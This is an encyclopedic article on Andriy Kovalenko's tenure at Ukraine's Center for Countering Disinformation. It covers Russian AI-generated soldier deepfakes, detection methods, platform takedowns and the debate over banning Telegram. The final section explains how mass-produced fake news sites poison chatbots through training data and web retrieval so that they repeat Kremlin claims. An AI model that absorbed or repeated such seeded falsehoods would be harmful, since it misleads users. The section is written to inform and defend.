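# Andriy Kovalenko on Ukraine's countermeasures to AI-driven disinformation

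## Andriy Kovalenko and the Center for Countering Disinformation

Andriy Kovalenko is a Ukrainian former journalist who headed the Center for Countering Disinformation from January 2024 until 28 September 2026. The Center is a working body of Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, where the president and senior ministers coordinate security policy. Its staff track disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread to deceive, and respond to it publicly. Russia is the main source. As head, Kovalenko often spoke about propaganda that Russia makes or spreads with AI, and about Ukraine's countermeasures: monitoring and public correction, pressure on online platforms, work with allies, and media literacy.

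Kovalenko took a sociology degree in Kyiv, wrote for the newspapers *Segodnya* and *Komentari*, and edited the website of the television channel Espreso. From 2015 he worked at the news site Depo.ua, where he was editor-in-chief in 2019 and 2020. He then worked in communications at the State Agency of Fisheries and the State Inspectorate of Urban Planning, and ran the media side of a local election campaign for Servant of the People, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's party. He holds the rank of lieutenant in the Armed Forces. He was already a deputy head of the Center when Zelenskyy appointed him head by decree on 26 January 2024, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *Zelenskyy appoints Kovalenko head of Center for Countering Disinformation at NSDC*.

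On 17 September 2026, eleven days before the decree, sources told the media watchdog Detector Media that Kovalenko had submitted his resignation because he wanted to change the direction of his work. They expected him to stay in the security sector and run a "cognitive and analytical domain", according to Бережна's *Андрій Коваленко йде з посади керівника Центру протидії дезінформації* (2026) in the magazine Focus. In a Telegram statement on 28 September, Kovalenko credited his team with building an institution, creating new media products and strengthening cooperation with foreign partners. He said he was glad to move on and would remain in national security work and in the "cognitive" contest with Russia. The statement, as quoted in 24 Канал's *Настав час рухатися далі* (2026), does not name a new job. 24 Канал rounds his term to three years, but it was closer to two years and eight months.

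The Council confirmed the dismissal, made by presidential decree 971/2026, in a notice on its website titled *Анаїт Хоперія призначена виконувачкою обов’язків керівника Центру протидії дезінформації*. It also announced that Anait Khoperia had become acting head on 1 October 2026. Khoperia, a lawyer, joined the Center in June 2021, two months after it opened, as a manager for international cooperation. She rose to deputy head and also ran the department that counters information threats to national security, so her appointment suggests continuity.

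The Center has had an acting head before. Its first head, Polina Lysenko, started in April 2021 and went on maternity leave that August. Her deputy, Andrii Shapovalov, then stood in for more than two years. A permanent head was at work for about three of the five and a half years between the Center's opening and Khoperia's appointment, and for nearly all of that time the head was Kovalenko.

### The Center's mandate and its limits

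The Council decided to create the Center on 11 March 2021, and Zelenskyy enacted the decision eight days later by decree 106. A second decree, 187/2021 of 7 May, set out how the Center works and capped its staff at 52. The president appoints and dismisses the head on the proposal of the Council's Secretary, who directs the Center's work, as Kyiv Post's *Zelensky approves regulation on Center for Countering Disinformation* reported at the time.

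Most of the tasks in the regulation are analytical. The staff monitor the information space, study current threats and try to forecast new ones, supply the Council with analysis, and help draft and review the national information security strategy. They may request data and reference material from ministries, police, intelligence agencies, prosecutors, local governments and companies, according to *Про Центр протидії дезінформації* (2021), a summary by Ukraine's National Academy of Internal Affairs (NAVS). The Center cannot punish anyone, but when its staff find a violation, they can make a submission to the Council and can also go public.

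Public communication is a large part of the work. In May 2025 Kovalenko listed Telegram, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Viber and YouTube among the Center's outlets, and put the total media coverage of its materials at more than 1.7 billion. In the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *To overcome the enemy's lies* (2025), he said the number was about the need for truthful information, not popularity. The figure measures exposure, not whether anyone changed their mind, and it can count the same person many times.

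In 2021 the civic group Centre UA welcomed the attempt to coordinate state bodies against disinformation but objected to where Zelenskyy had placed the new Center. The Center is outside the executive branch, so parliament cannot supervise it as it supervises a ministry. The group argued that a president who controls the Center could use it against the political opposition. It also held that the decree took policy-making away from the culture ministry, and that the Constitution gives the president no authority to issue orders to the Cabinet. Centre UA proposed that the ministry make policy, an agency within the ministry carry it out, and a separate body coordinate the security services.

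The point about control follows from the regulation, which lets the president hire and fire the head. The warning about the opposition, made weeks after the Center opened, was a forecast of what such a structure permits. The Center's lack of any power to punish partly answers that warning. But a state body can do damage just by naming people, as critics argued in 2022 about the Center's list of foreign speakers it accused of echoing Russian propaganda. That dispute predates Kovalenko's leadership. His earlier campaign work for the president's party is the sort of background that makes people uneasy about a body whose head answers to the president, but it is not evidence that he used the post for partisan ends.

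A more recent criticism concerns coordination. In *Стратегія інформаційної безпеки 2021-2025 років*, Бурдяк, Спесивцева and colleagues (2026) assessed how Ukraine carried out its information security strategy for that period. They work mainly at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a Ukrainian non-governmental organization. The strategy made the Council responsible for coordinating executive bodies on information security, partly through the Center, while the Cabinet coordinated the ministries. The reviewers found no procedures for how these bodies should exchange analysis, settle decisions that cut across departments, or coordinate in a crisis. The action plan called for a coordination mechanism, but counted the task as done once the mechanism had been drafted. The reviewers do not object to having many bodies involved, and doubt that putting everything in one agency would be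 realistic or desirable.

### The other center

The Center is easy to confuse with the Centre for Strategic Communication and Information Security, also known as Spravdi, the name of its website. The government set up Spravdi in the same month, March 2021, under what was then the Ministry of Culture and Information Policy. Both bodies publish rebuttals of Russian claims, but Spravdi has a wider communications role. Its staff write messages for the whole government to use and develop narratives to strengthen Ukraine's image. Spravdi's *About the Centre* describes it as a joint effort of the state and civil society.

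The two also answer to different authorities. Kovalenko's Center is part of the Council and so, in practice, answers to the president. The Centre for Strategic Communication belongs to the executive branch, but its position there has changed. The government renamed the culture ministry in September 2024 and again at the end of 2025, when it also moved some of the ministry's powers elsewhere. At her confirmation hearing, the culture minister defended moving strategic communications to the Cabinet, arguing that a single government center should coordinate them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Strategic communications should be coordinated from one place*. The Centre for Strategic Communication is now under the State Committee for Television and Radio Broadcasting, which hires the Centre's head on contract.

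The formal mandates of the Centre for Strategic Communication and Kovalenko's Center overlap considerably. The former's new statute, Державний комітет телебачення і радіомовлення України's *Статут державної установи «Центр стратегічних комунікацій та інформаційної безпеки»* (2026), charges it with detecting and analyzing disinformation and responding to information attacks. It also grants nearly the same right to request data from state bodies that Kovalenko's Center has had since 2021. This overlap makes the reviewers' complaint about missing procedures more pressing. CEDEM held the two expert meetings for its review jointly with the Centre for Strategic Communication, so one of the overlapping bodies took part in the consultation.

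### Deepfakes, partial deepfakes and information operations

Synthetic media, the broadest term for what the Center's staff look for, covers video, sound, images or text made or altered with AI. One example is a picture of a wounded soldier hugging his daughter, neither of whom exists. The Center has warned that people post such pictures to stir emotion, attract engagement or collect personal data.

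A deepfake is a realistic fake recording that gives a person a face, voice or words that are not theirs, such as a video in which a well-known general announces a retreat he never ordered. A partial deepfake is a real video with an AI-generated voice or invented scenes added. For example, someone might take genuine footage of a soldier in a trench and add a synthetic voice complaining that his commanders have abandoned him.

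Deepfakes and partial deepfakes overlap. In the Center's April 2025 list of AI-made content, which appears in Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare*, swapping a person's voice produces a deepfake, while adding an AI-generated voice to a real video produces a partial one. The man in the trench fits both descriptions. The narrower term is still useful because every frame of a partial deepfake may be authentic, so a viewer who looks only for odd hands or a flickering face may find nothing wrong.

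An information operation is a planned effort to spread chosen messages to a target audience, and the Center counts each one as a single case, however many posts it involves. If a dozen versions of the trench video go out through forty Telegram channels in one week to discourage men from enlisting, that is one operation. Two operations in the Center's statistics can therefore differ enormously in size.

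The national information security strategy of December 2021 named Russian information operations as a threat but did not separately address deepfakes, generative AI or the mass production of synthetic media. Бурдяк and colleagues do not blame its drafters, because generative AI was not yet in wide use. They criticise the failure to update the strategy by the end of 2025, even though the culture ministry acknowledged in its own closing report that hostile campaigns increasingly used deepfakes, bot networks and automated content. Kovalenko therefore spent his first two years in charge dealing with AI-made propaganda under a strategy that did not discuss it.

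### The threat as Kovalenko described it

In 2025, Kovalenko described the threat in his own name in an opinion column for the Ukrainian news site LIGA and in an overview of the previous month's AI trends, which the Center posted on Telegram. The overview dates from about May 2025, judging by two reports on it. UNN's *Russia is "poisoning" AI language models with fakes about Ukraine* links to a story of 2 May, and the other report repeats a count of AI operations that the Center had released on 22 April.

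In *Artificial intelligence and the information war of the future*, Kovalenko asks readers to imagine thousands of AI bots that pose as Ukrainians and spread "despair" and "betrayal", with highly realistic photos and videos. That scenario is hypothetical, but he stated as fact that Russia was testing neural networks that could generate fake news in real time, imitate the voices of Ukrainian military personnel and produce deepfake "testimonies" for social media.

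The choice of soldiers makes sense given what Kovalenko said elsewhere about Russian propaganda. In the spring of 2025, he said that its main theme inside Ukraine was to discredit mobilization and set civilians against the military, while in the West it was that the Ukrainian government did not want peace (Shostal, 2025, *Civilian Against Military. NSDC Expert Named Main 'Fake' About Ukraine*). An apparent soldier who says that his commanders are wasting lives serves the first theme better than an anonymous channel making the same claim.

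In the overview, he described a method already in use. Algorithms process millions of social media posts and classify the mood of the people who wrote them. The results form an emotional map of a society, showing where people are anxious, tired or disappointed. False stories are then directed at those places. Kovalenko called this "precision psychological pressure, amplified by neural networks", according to Odessa Journal's *Center for Counteracting Disinformation*.

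Every step in this chain is technically ordinary. Companies have long used software to gauge the mood of posts about their products, and advertisers target messages by audience. The best reason to take the claim seriously is that a state at war with a large propaganda budget would have good reason to combine the two. It is harder to show that this happened. If a false story about mobilization reaches tired people, its makers may have used a map of public mood, or they may simply have known that Ukrainians are tired after years of war. Distinguishing between these explanations would require leaked documents or a pattern of placement too precise to be guesswork, and the press reports of the overview contain no such evidence.

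Independent Ukrainian analysts agreed with Kovalenko about where disinformation was heading. CEDEM's *How Information Warfare Approaches Have Evolved* (December 2025) described disinformation as an industry that had become almost entirely automated that year, with AI writing, producing and distributing the lies. This goes further than any of Kovalenko's statements about automation. It supports his general account, but not his specific claim about emotional maps.

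Kovalenko saw the problem as broader than Russia and fake videos. The column cites China, where the government has obliged AI companies to build in "ideological protection", so that Baidu's model ERNIE censors references to Tiananmen or Taiwan. The overview warns of language model poisoning, the practice of filling the web with false pages so that chatbots repeat their claims. It also discusses at length autonomous drones, which he treated as part of the same technological contest.

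Ukraine uses AI too. "We work with AI every day, use it ourselves", Kovalenko wrote of the Center in the LIGA column. According to Odessa Journal, machine learning models detect unusual patterns in messages, bot networks posting in step, and artificial boosting of Telegram channels. These are all signs of coordination, but volunteers raising money for a brigade may also post the same text within the same hour, so a person still has to check who is behind the accounts and whether their claims are false.

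## Monitoring and public debunking

When software flags a burst of suspicious posts, the Center's staff can ignore them or answer them in public and risk drawing attention to them. Kovalenko leaned towards answering, even when a fake looked minor. In a comment to the news site Glavkom, which 112.ua relayed, he said that anyone who claims Ukrainians "do not notice" a fake should have numbers to prove it. Popular bloggers may see nothing on Telegram while a clip spreads on TikTok, YouTube or Viber. He said his staff relied on figures from AI-based software and reacted when a fake was spreading in Ukraine. He added that schoolchildren of 10 to 14 notice fakes that people of 25 to 35 miss.

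Kovalenko also argued in 112.ua's *How do Russians use Western media?* that Western newsrooms have no template that casts Ukrainians as good and Russians as bad, so the advantage goes to whoever brings them information faster and better. The Center warned in January 2026 that AI lets Russia make fakes in bulk with few resources, and that realistic video is harder to recognize quickly, which helps it spread through social media algorithms.

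These videos spread in stages, which supports the case for debunking them quickly. *Deepfakes of frontline Ukrainian soldiers aim to undermine morale* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a pattern found by Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company. A new or anonymous account posts a clip on TikTok or Telegram. If it attracts likes and comments, other accounts repost it on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, and pro-Russian bloggers and websites pick it up later. A warning issued while the clip is still on one obscure account can reach journalists before the copies do. Hybrid CoE (2024), a European research center on hybrid threats, drew a similar lesson from Ukrainian practice. It called rapid refutation a necessary condition for countering disinformation campaigns, though this does not mean it is sufficient.

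The Center's workload is heavy for a body with at most 52 staff. By May 2025 it had identified 21,335 information threats in just over four years, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. That is an average of about 14 a day.

### One clip, from TikTok to a public warning

On 19 January 2026 the Center warned of a continuing wave of AI-made videos in which soldiers complain about shortages of food and equipment, as Kohanets reported in *Ukraine Warns AI Fake “Soldier Videos” Flood Social Media*. Kohanets does not explain how the staff found or checked any of the videos. A clip from the previous autumn is better documented. In it, a weeping young man in uniform says he is on his way to Chasiv Yar, a town in the Donetsk region, and does not want to die at 23.

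The Kyiv Independent's *AI soldiers* traced the clip to an anonymous TikTok account that appeared to be its original source. The account had posted at least a dozen similar videos, some with more than two million views. The Center may have found the clip through software, an employee or a tip from the public, but this is undocumented. The time between the first post and the Center's first comment is also unknown, which matters because public debunking depends on speed.

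Ukraine's minimum draft age is 25, so the army could not have conscripted a 23-year-old man. The newspaper ran the clip through Hive Moderation, a detection tool, which attributed both the audio and the video to Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video model. Several of the account's videos still had the Sora watermark. The German broadcaster DW ran a reverse image search on screenshots, and its *Fact check* (2025) also concluded that AI had generated the video.

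The Center claimed that the face belonged to a Russian citizen but, the Kyiv Independent noted, gave no further details. A face generated from a text prompt need not belong to a real person, so a match would suggest that someone had supplied the man's likeness. Without a name or a photograph for comparison, outsiders could not test the claim.

In other cases the Center gave more of its reasoning, usually starting with visible and audible flaws. When supposed fighters from the Azov unit complained that their commanders had abandoned them, the Center pointed to unnatural pauses, swallowed words, a "glassy" look and men who blinked too rarely or too often, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Info about 'Azov fighters' who allegedly complain about command* (2025). Seven weeks later, according to Espreso's *Russia deploys AI-generated Ukrainian soldiers to fake frontline 'collapse'* (2025), it listed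 flickering facial contours, odd shadows and a monotonous delivery without natural pauses. It also said that "special software" had confirmed the use of AI, a description too vague for other researchers to repeat the test.

Checking with the military unit a speaker claims to belong to is often more reliable than analyzing the speaker's face. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreading fake videos featuring alleged Ukrainian soldier* describes a man who claimed to serve in the 114th Territorial Defense Brigade and urged troops to march on Kyiv. The Center contacted the brigade, which said it had no such soldier. The Center's staff believed the man was a Russian actor, so AI detection might have found nothing wrong with the footage. However, a brigade accused of neglecting its men has a motive to deny everything. The check also fails when the speaker names no unit, and ArmyInform's *A unit in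 a swamp, a soldier without a name* (2026) covers a fake of roughly that kind.

Civic fact-checkers sometimes document their work more fully. VoxCheck, a Ukrainian project, examined a video in which a woman said her husband and half his brigade had disappeared. Its experts noted that almost nothing moved except her lips and that her voice sounded robotic. Sensity's tool then gave a 99% probability that the clip was AI-generated and detected artificial lip-syncing, according to Detector Media's *The fake video about the “disappearance of half a brigade”*. VoxCheck is not fully independent of the Center, since the two have run joint projects, but readers can see how it checked the video.

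The Center posts its warnings on Telegram, Facebook and its own website, sometimes with a "Generated by AI" stamp across the images. News outlets then repeat them. One version of the shortages story went from the Center to the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV and then to 112.ua's *AI-Generated Deepfakes*, which added general remarks about AI but no new checking. A reader who sees the warning in three places may think that three newsrooms have confirmed it. The British charity Full Fact did more checking on a video of a crying soldier. Its *Fake video of Ukrainian soldier crying circulates online* cites the Center's "deepfake" label as supporting evidence, along with the record of the TikTok account that first posted the video. The account's other clips included one of a soldier who seemed to cry blood.

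Warnings can lose their caveats when others repeat them. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) discusses a video in which supposed members of the 117th Brigade call for a general to overthrow the government. The main text reports that the Center "suggested" the video used deepfake technology, but the caption under the screenshot says the Center "determined" this.

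### What the view counts measure

In April 2025 the Center announced that it had recorded 191 Russian information operations with AI-generated content since the start of the year, with at least 84.5 million views in total. That is about 12 operations a week and an average of about 442,000 views per operation. The count covers less than four months, though it is sometimes taken for the total for 2025.

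That average is a poor guide to a typical operation. If five of the 191 had drawn 10 million views each, the other 186 would have shared the remaining 34.5 million, or about 185,000 each. Ukrinform, which reported the count, gives no breakdown, so nobody outside the Center can tell whether the views were spread evenly or came mostly from a few operations. The count also covers very different kinds of content, including deepfakes, videos made to look like reports by reputable media, sentimental pictures of soldiers' families, and posts on X that show Russia in a good light. The X posts may have had few Ukrainian viewers.

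View counts can also overstate how many people saw a clip, because the same user may watch it five times or see it on three platforms, and bots can inflate the total. Kovalenko said in December 2025 that Russian bot farms wrote more than 67% of the comments in Ukrainian Telegram channels, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The war on Telegram* (2025). If that is even roughly right, engagement figures from those channels greatly overstate human engagement. The fact-checking site StopFake found many bot-like accounts commenting on AI-made videos of soldiers, creating an illusion of mass support for laying down arms. Even an accurate count of human viewers would include people who laughed at the fake or scrolled past.

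Sources outside the Ukrainian state confirm that the videos exist but give a more mixed picture of their reach. In August 2026 NewsGuard, an American company that tracks false claims online, reported on deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. The clips drew about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). If the clips are counted as one operation, that is less than a third of the Center's average. One case cannot refute an average, and some of the soldier videos drew far more views. But this case shows that a deepfake of a real politician can make international news even with a modest audience.

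The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, studied AI videos that show Russian soldiers in places Russia has not captured. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, found that Russian sources increasingly relied on these videos to claim territory. By November the institute had identified 35 likely examples, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026), which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. In one, a flag jumps from one edge to the other on its pole, and in another, an oversized soldier vanishes.

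The institute's Daniel Mealie judged that individual combat units had made these videos on their own initiative, though he also saw them as part of a wider campaign to make Russian victory look inevitable. Sources told the *Financial Times* that officers under pressure for results invent captures to please their superiors. Some of the deception may therefore have been aimed at Russian generals. By the Center's definition, a colonel's faked flag video barely counts as an information operation until the Defense Ministry reposts it, as it did with several clips.

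The largest number in circulation comes from Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection. The Center publicized Sensity's research in April 2026, and Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* gave the finding as more than 1,000 synthetic videos. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, Sensity found more than 1,000 "similar videos" and identified a core set of 60 that AI had manipulated. Both versions could be true if the 60 are just the videos that Sensity studied closely. If only those 60 were manipulated, the Center's version overstates the confirmed cases more than sixteenfold.

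Sensity AI's conclusions about effects are weaker than its detection work. *Targeted Cognitive Effects Across the Narrative Kill Chain* sorts the videos by whether they target Ukrainian troops, the Ukrainian public or Western opinion. It argues that the campaign can succeed without viral clips or mass belief, because repetition and fatigue are enough. That might be true, but Sensity infers the intended effects from the content and does not measure soldiers' morale or civilians' trust. This theory is also very hard to disprove, because low viewership or disbelief would not count against it. Sensity did the research alongside intelligence agencies inside and outside Ukraine, so the work is not fully independent of the governments that cite it.

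### Do corrections work?

Public corrections often come late. Euromaidan Press' *Russia floods social media with AI-generated fake videos of "surrendering" Ukrainian soldiers* (2025) reported that the news agency AFP had found dozens of fake videos of soldiers weeping or surrendering, which collected millions of views in November 2025 before platforms intervened. Corrections also do not stay attached to the clip. In September 2026, Full Fact had to address a fake video of a crying soldier again because someone had put it into a compilation on Facebook, according to its *Video compilation includes fake video of crying Ukrainian soldier shared on Facebook* (2026). The Center can ask platforms to remove copies, but publishing a warning does not remove them.

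The experimental evidence is fairly encouraging for people who see a correction. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. There was little support for the old fear that corrections make people believe a falsehood more strongly.

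The effects of video may be harder to undo. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed volunteers a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some volunteers first read a warning that the video was fake. Most still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this. Still, the result raises doubts about a method that consists largely of labeling pictures "Generated by AI". A mother may accept that a weeping conscript is AI-generated and still feel worse about the draft. None of these experiments tested Ukrainians in wartime, and the Center has not published a trial of its own warnings.

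Kovalenko's rule of reacting only when a fake spreads in Ukraine is a sensible response to the worry that debunking a fake publicizes it. Experiments on belief do not settle that worry. Researchers choose who sees the correction, so the results do not measure how many Ukrainians would never have heard of a fake if the Center had kept quiet. That number depends on how far a fake must spread before the Center reacts. Kovalenko gave no figure in his comment to Glavkom, so a fake with 2,000 views on TikTok and one with two million both count as spreading.

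### When detection goes wrong

Some of the signs the Center uses to identify fake videos contradict each other. It counted pauses against the Azov video and a lack of pauses against the November videos. It also treats both too much and too little blinking as suspicious. A genuine video that a frightened or exhausted man filmed of himself on a bad phone could show several of these signs.

Detection software has a different weakness, in that many of its alarms can be false when fakes are rare. If a tool catches every fake and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine videos, scanning 10,000 soldier videos, 100 of them fake, will produce 100 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A high score from a detector is therefore not proof that a video is fake. The Center's staff probably do better than this example, because they run the software on clips that already look suspicious and can also phone the brigade.

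Ukrainian soldiers do sometimes lack equipment and complain about it. If the Center labeled a genuine appeal as AI, it would discredit a soldier with a real complaint and help the commander who had failed him. None of the cases described above shows the Center making that mistake, but people can come to doubt real footage even without it. Researchers at University College Cork analyzed wartime posts on Twitter and found that much of the misinformation about deepfakes came from people labeling real footage as fake, according to Lero's *First ever study of wartime deepfakes reveals their impact on news media*. They warned that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. The study was observational, so it cannot show that warnings caused the distrust.

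Russia already benefits from doubt about whether videos are real. RFE/RL's *'Not AI'* recounts how a Ukrainian officer filmed himself walking through a town near Kupyansk that Moscow claimed to have taken, and Russian commentators said his video was AI-generated. The Center argued in April 2026 that Russia's ultimate aim is an information chaos in which people can dismiss any truth as a deepfake. On that view, every warning does some harm, and vague warnings do the most because they teach people to distrust video without showing them how to check it.

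### A government as judge of truth

The most serious dispute about the Center's judgement, which did not involve AI, was over a list it published in July 2022 of people it accused of promoting messages in line with Russian propaganda. The list included the American senator Rand Paul, the former congresswoman Tulsi Gabbard, the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Greenwald called it "McCarthyite idiocy". The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, said the list appeared to be an attempt to discredit and silence analysts who disagreed with Kyiv. Peter Goettler of the libertarian Cato Institute, whose colleague Doug Bandow was on the list, argued more broadly that a government agency that separates truth from disinformation may end up attacking opinions the government dislikes. He asked Kyiv to withdraw the accusations and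 apologize. The Center took the list off its website but put up an updated one that October.

The usual reply is that the Center cannot punish anyone. That may satisfy a US senator but not Goettler, who complained about smears. It would also do little to reassure a Ukrainian academic, because a wartime accusation from a security council body could end their career.

Goettler's argument applies much better to the list than to the videos. Whether a brigade has a certain soldier is a question of fact that the state is well placed to answer and journalists can often check, as they did with the Chasiv Yar clip. But Ukraine's government is a party to the argument over whether Mearsheimer's views on the causes of the war amount to Russian propaganda, which is a matter of opinion. Even rebuttals of fake videos can mix fact-checking with morale messages. ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency,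 followed its account of the nameless soldier with the day's tally of Russian losses, including 970 troops.

The list appeared a year and a half before Kovalenko took over, and he is not known to have commented on it. The warnings described here from his time in charge concern videos, images and accounts, and none targets a Western commentator. That suggests a change of emphasis, but the flood of AI video would be enough to explain it, and it is not evidence that he stopped naming people. In May 2025 the Council still counted the exposure of "agents of influence" among the Center's achievements, without naming them or explaining how the Center had decided who they were.

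## What platforms, AI companies and lawmakers should do

The Center can warn people about a fake video but cannot remove it, so Kovalenko's statements about platforms dealt mostly with cooperation. He wanted companies to answer the Center's requests quickly and, in time, to catch Russian propaganda without being asked. He said little about regulating AI-generated content. He is not known to have publicly called for mandatory labels on AI-made videos, or for legal liability for the platforms that host them or the companies whose models produce them.

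In the first half of 2024, Kovalenko said the Center was working with TikTok and Meta and was in contact with YouTube. He also planned meetings with Telegram channels and Viber representatives, according to UNN's *CPA plans measures to counter Russian disinformation on Telegram and Viber*.

### How the Center asks for a removal

dev.ua's *TikTok videos are disrupting mobilization in Ukraine* includes an interview in which Kovalenko described the procedure at a Kyiv cybersecurity forum in March 2025. The Center's staff tell the platform which Ukrainian law a post breaks, or point to a court verdict against the person behind it. The platform then checks whether the post breaks its own community rules and decides what to do. The two sides sometimes disagree, and Kovalenko said the Center had "no magic button" for switching content off.

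Kovalenko thought TikTok responded fastest of the social networks. He also named Google as a partner, according to UNN's *Ukraine has constant communication with TikTok*. His most specific request was for TikTok to block videos by hashtag. Russian propagandists reuse the same set of hashtags, especially on videos about mobilization, so software could find new uploads before anyone reported them. He told dev.ua that TikTok was trying to adapt its algorithm to do this, but told UNN that the matter had been discussed and not resolved.

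Hashtags are more useful for deciding which videos to check first than which to delete. Blocking hashtags would be fast and cheap, which matters when a single account can post videos of a dozen AI-generated soldiers in a few weeks. But propagandists can quickly change their hashtags, and a soldier's wife with a real complaint about the draft office may use the same ones.

In 2024 Kovalenko said that Russia had lost more than 2,600 TikTok channels since the spring but was still running thousands, according to UNN's *TikTok deletes over 2600 Russian propaganda channels*. He later said that Russia had increased its capacity to create pages on TikTok fivefold. The number of deleted channels is therefore a poor measure of how much propaganda Ukrainians still see.

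The best-documented recent case came just after Kovalenko left the Center. On 5 October 2026, the Center announced that TikTok had removed more than 1,000 videos and photos about Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan where Russia builds the attack drones it fires at Ukrainian cities. The Center says Alabuga's factories use underage workers. TikTok also acted against more than 40 accounts and blocked six of them under its rules on human exploitation, as KP.UA's *TikTok видалив понад 1000 публікацій про "Алабугу" на запит ЦПД* reported. TikTok improved its automatic detection of similar posts and was still investigating a possible network of linked accounts.

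The announcement doesn't indicate that any of the posts were AI-made. The case shows that the Center's requests can lead to large-scale removals, but the stated grounds were breaches of TikTok's rules, and a rule against exploiting people applies whether or not a video is real. Such a rule is harder to apply to a video of a synthetic soldier weeping about his commanders. The Center did say that TikTok accounts spreading AI-made videos in favor of "peace at any cost" would be blocked, according to UNN's *AI-generated videos promoting the narrative of "peace at any cost"*. Calling for peace is lawful political speech, so removal has to be justified on other grounds, such as fake accounts or undisclosed AI.

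Kovalenko said much less about what he wanted from X and Meta. UNN's *Russian propaganda has intensified on X and TikTok* reported that he warned, without making any demands, that Russia had stepped up its campaigns on X, TikTok and YouTube Shorts, with claims that Ukraine's government was illegitimate and that the West should cut military aid.

Independent reporting supports his ranking of the platforms. In November 2025 NBC News examined 21 AI-generated videos of supposed Ukrainian soldiers. TikTok and YouTube acted quickly, while Facebook and X lagged, according to Scroll.media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Is Being Used to Create Anti-Ukrainian Deepfakes*. The investigation also found that people could remove the marks OpenAI puts on Sora 2 videos. A platform that relies on those marks will miss videos whose marks have been removed.

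### Telegram

Telegram is the hardest case because Ukrainians use it for both private messages and news, and many of the most popular channels have anonymous owners. Andriy Yusov, a spokesman for military intelligence, said dialogue with the company was absent or "extremely unsatisfactory" and found TikTok more receptive, according to IMI's *Telegram is often used as legal DarkNet*.

On 20 September 2024 Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination center, part of the National Security and Defense Council, restricted Telegram on the work devices of officials, soldiers, security staff and operators of critical infrastructure. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, told the center that Russian services could read users' messages, even deleted ones. Other agencies said that Russia used the app to spread malware, locate users and adjust missile strikes, according to the Council. These arguments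 concern espionage, and a ban on work devices does not stop fake videos from spreading in public channels.

Kovalenko said that day that the decision was narrow. He said it did not apply to personal smartphones (UNN's *The ban on Telegram on official devices*) and that state bodies could keep their official pages (112.ua's *Who is restricted from accessing Telegram?*). Agencies were still in no hurry to comply (Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian officials and the military have been banned from using Telegram*, 2024), and the Council's secretary called the decision a recommendation to the government (dev.ua's *We need to carry out 'educational' work, not blatantly ban it*).

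Kovalenko opposed going as far as banning Telegram. When participants in a parliamentary roundtable called for a ban, he replied that banning or blocking the platform in Ukraine was impossible. According to Censor.NET's undated report *Rada Committee on Freedom of Speech called for finding ways to block Telegram*, he distinguished reading news on Telegram from using it to send sensitive documents. He argued that pro-Ukrainian channels had pushed pro-Russian ones out of the country's information space. He said the state should "work wisely" with the pro-Ukrainian channels and keep putting pressure on the others.

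Kovalenko's argument against banning Telegram has some merit. A ban would block channels that warn people about air raids and rebut Russian claims, while determined users could still reach Russian channels through a VPN. But he did not explain why a ban was impossible, and Ukraine had already blocked the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki in 2017. He also said in December 2025 that Russian bot farms wrote most of the comments in Ukrainian Telegram channels, so the friendly channels' victory seems less complete.

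Other officials disagreed with him and with each other. In 2024, 112.ua reported that the media regulator hoped Ukraine would soon block Telegram completely. Yaroslav Yurchyshyn, who chairs parliament's free speech committee, was still calling for a complete ban in February 2026, according to LB.ua's *Yaroslav Yurchyshyn* (2026). Budanov, by then head of the President's Office, preferred to identify channel owners and slow Telegram so that it worked mainly as a messenger, as Komersant Ukrainian's *Budanov spoke about blocking Telegram in Ukraine* reported. A senior police official, Nebytov, argued that a full block would only temporarily hinder Russian services from recruiting Ukrainians, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Блокування Telegram в Україні*.

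Budanov's proposal has an advantage over both a ban and Kovalenko's informal cooperation. If readers knew who owned a channel, they could judge its reports for themselves, and the state would not have to decide which channels were friendly. But an owner in occupied territory, or one who criticizes a powerful official, may have good reasons to stay anonymous.

### Are chatbots learning Russian propaganda?

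Kovalenko's main warning about AI companies' own products concerned language model poisoning. In his overview of AI trends in spring 2025, he said Russia mass-produced fake news sites and pseudo-analysis and optimized them for search engines. UNN reported that the aim was to get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to repeat Kremlin claims about "Nazi Ukraine" or American biological weapons without their makers intending it.

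False claims online can get into a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train models on large collections of web text, so a claim that appears on thousands of pages may influence what the model learns. Many chatbots also search the web when someone asks a question and write the answer from the pages they find. Search optimization most directly helps false claims get in through this second route, called retrieval. A company can exclude a site from its chatbot's searches in a day, while removing a false claim from a trained model may require more training.

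The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda*. It has published millions of articles since 2022 on hundreds of sites that pose as local news portals in dozens of countries. Much of the text is machine-translated from Russian state media, according to *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025) by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

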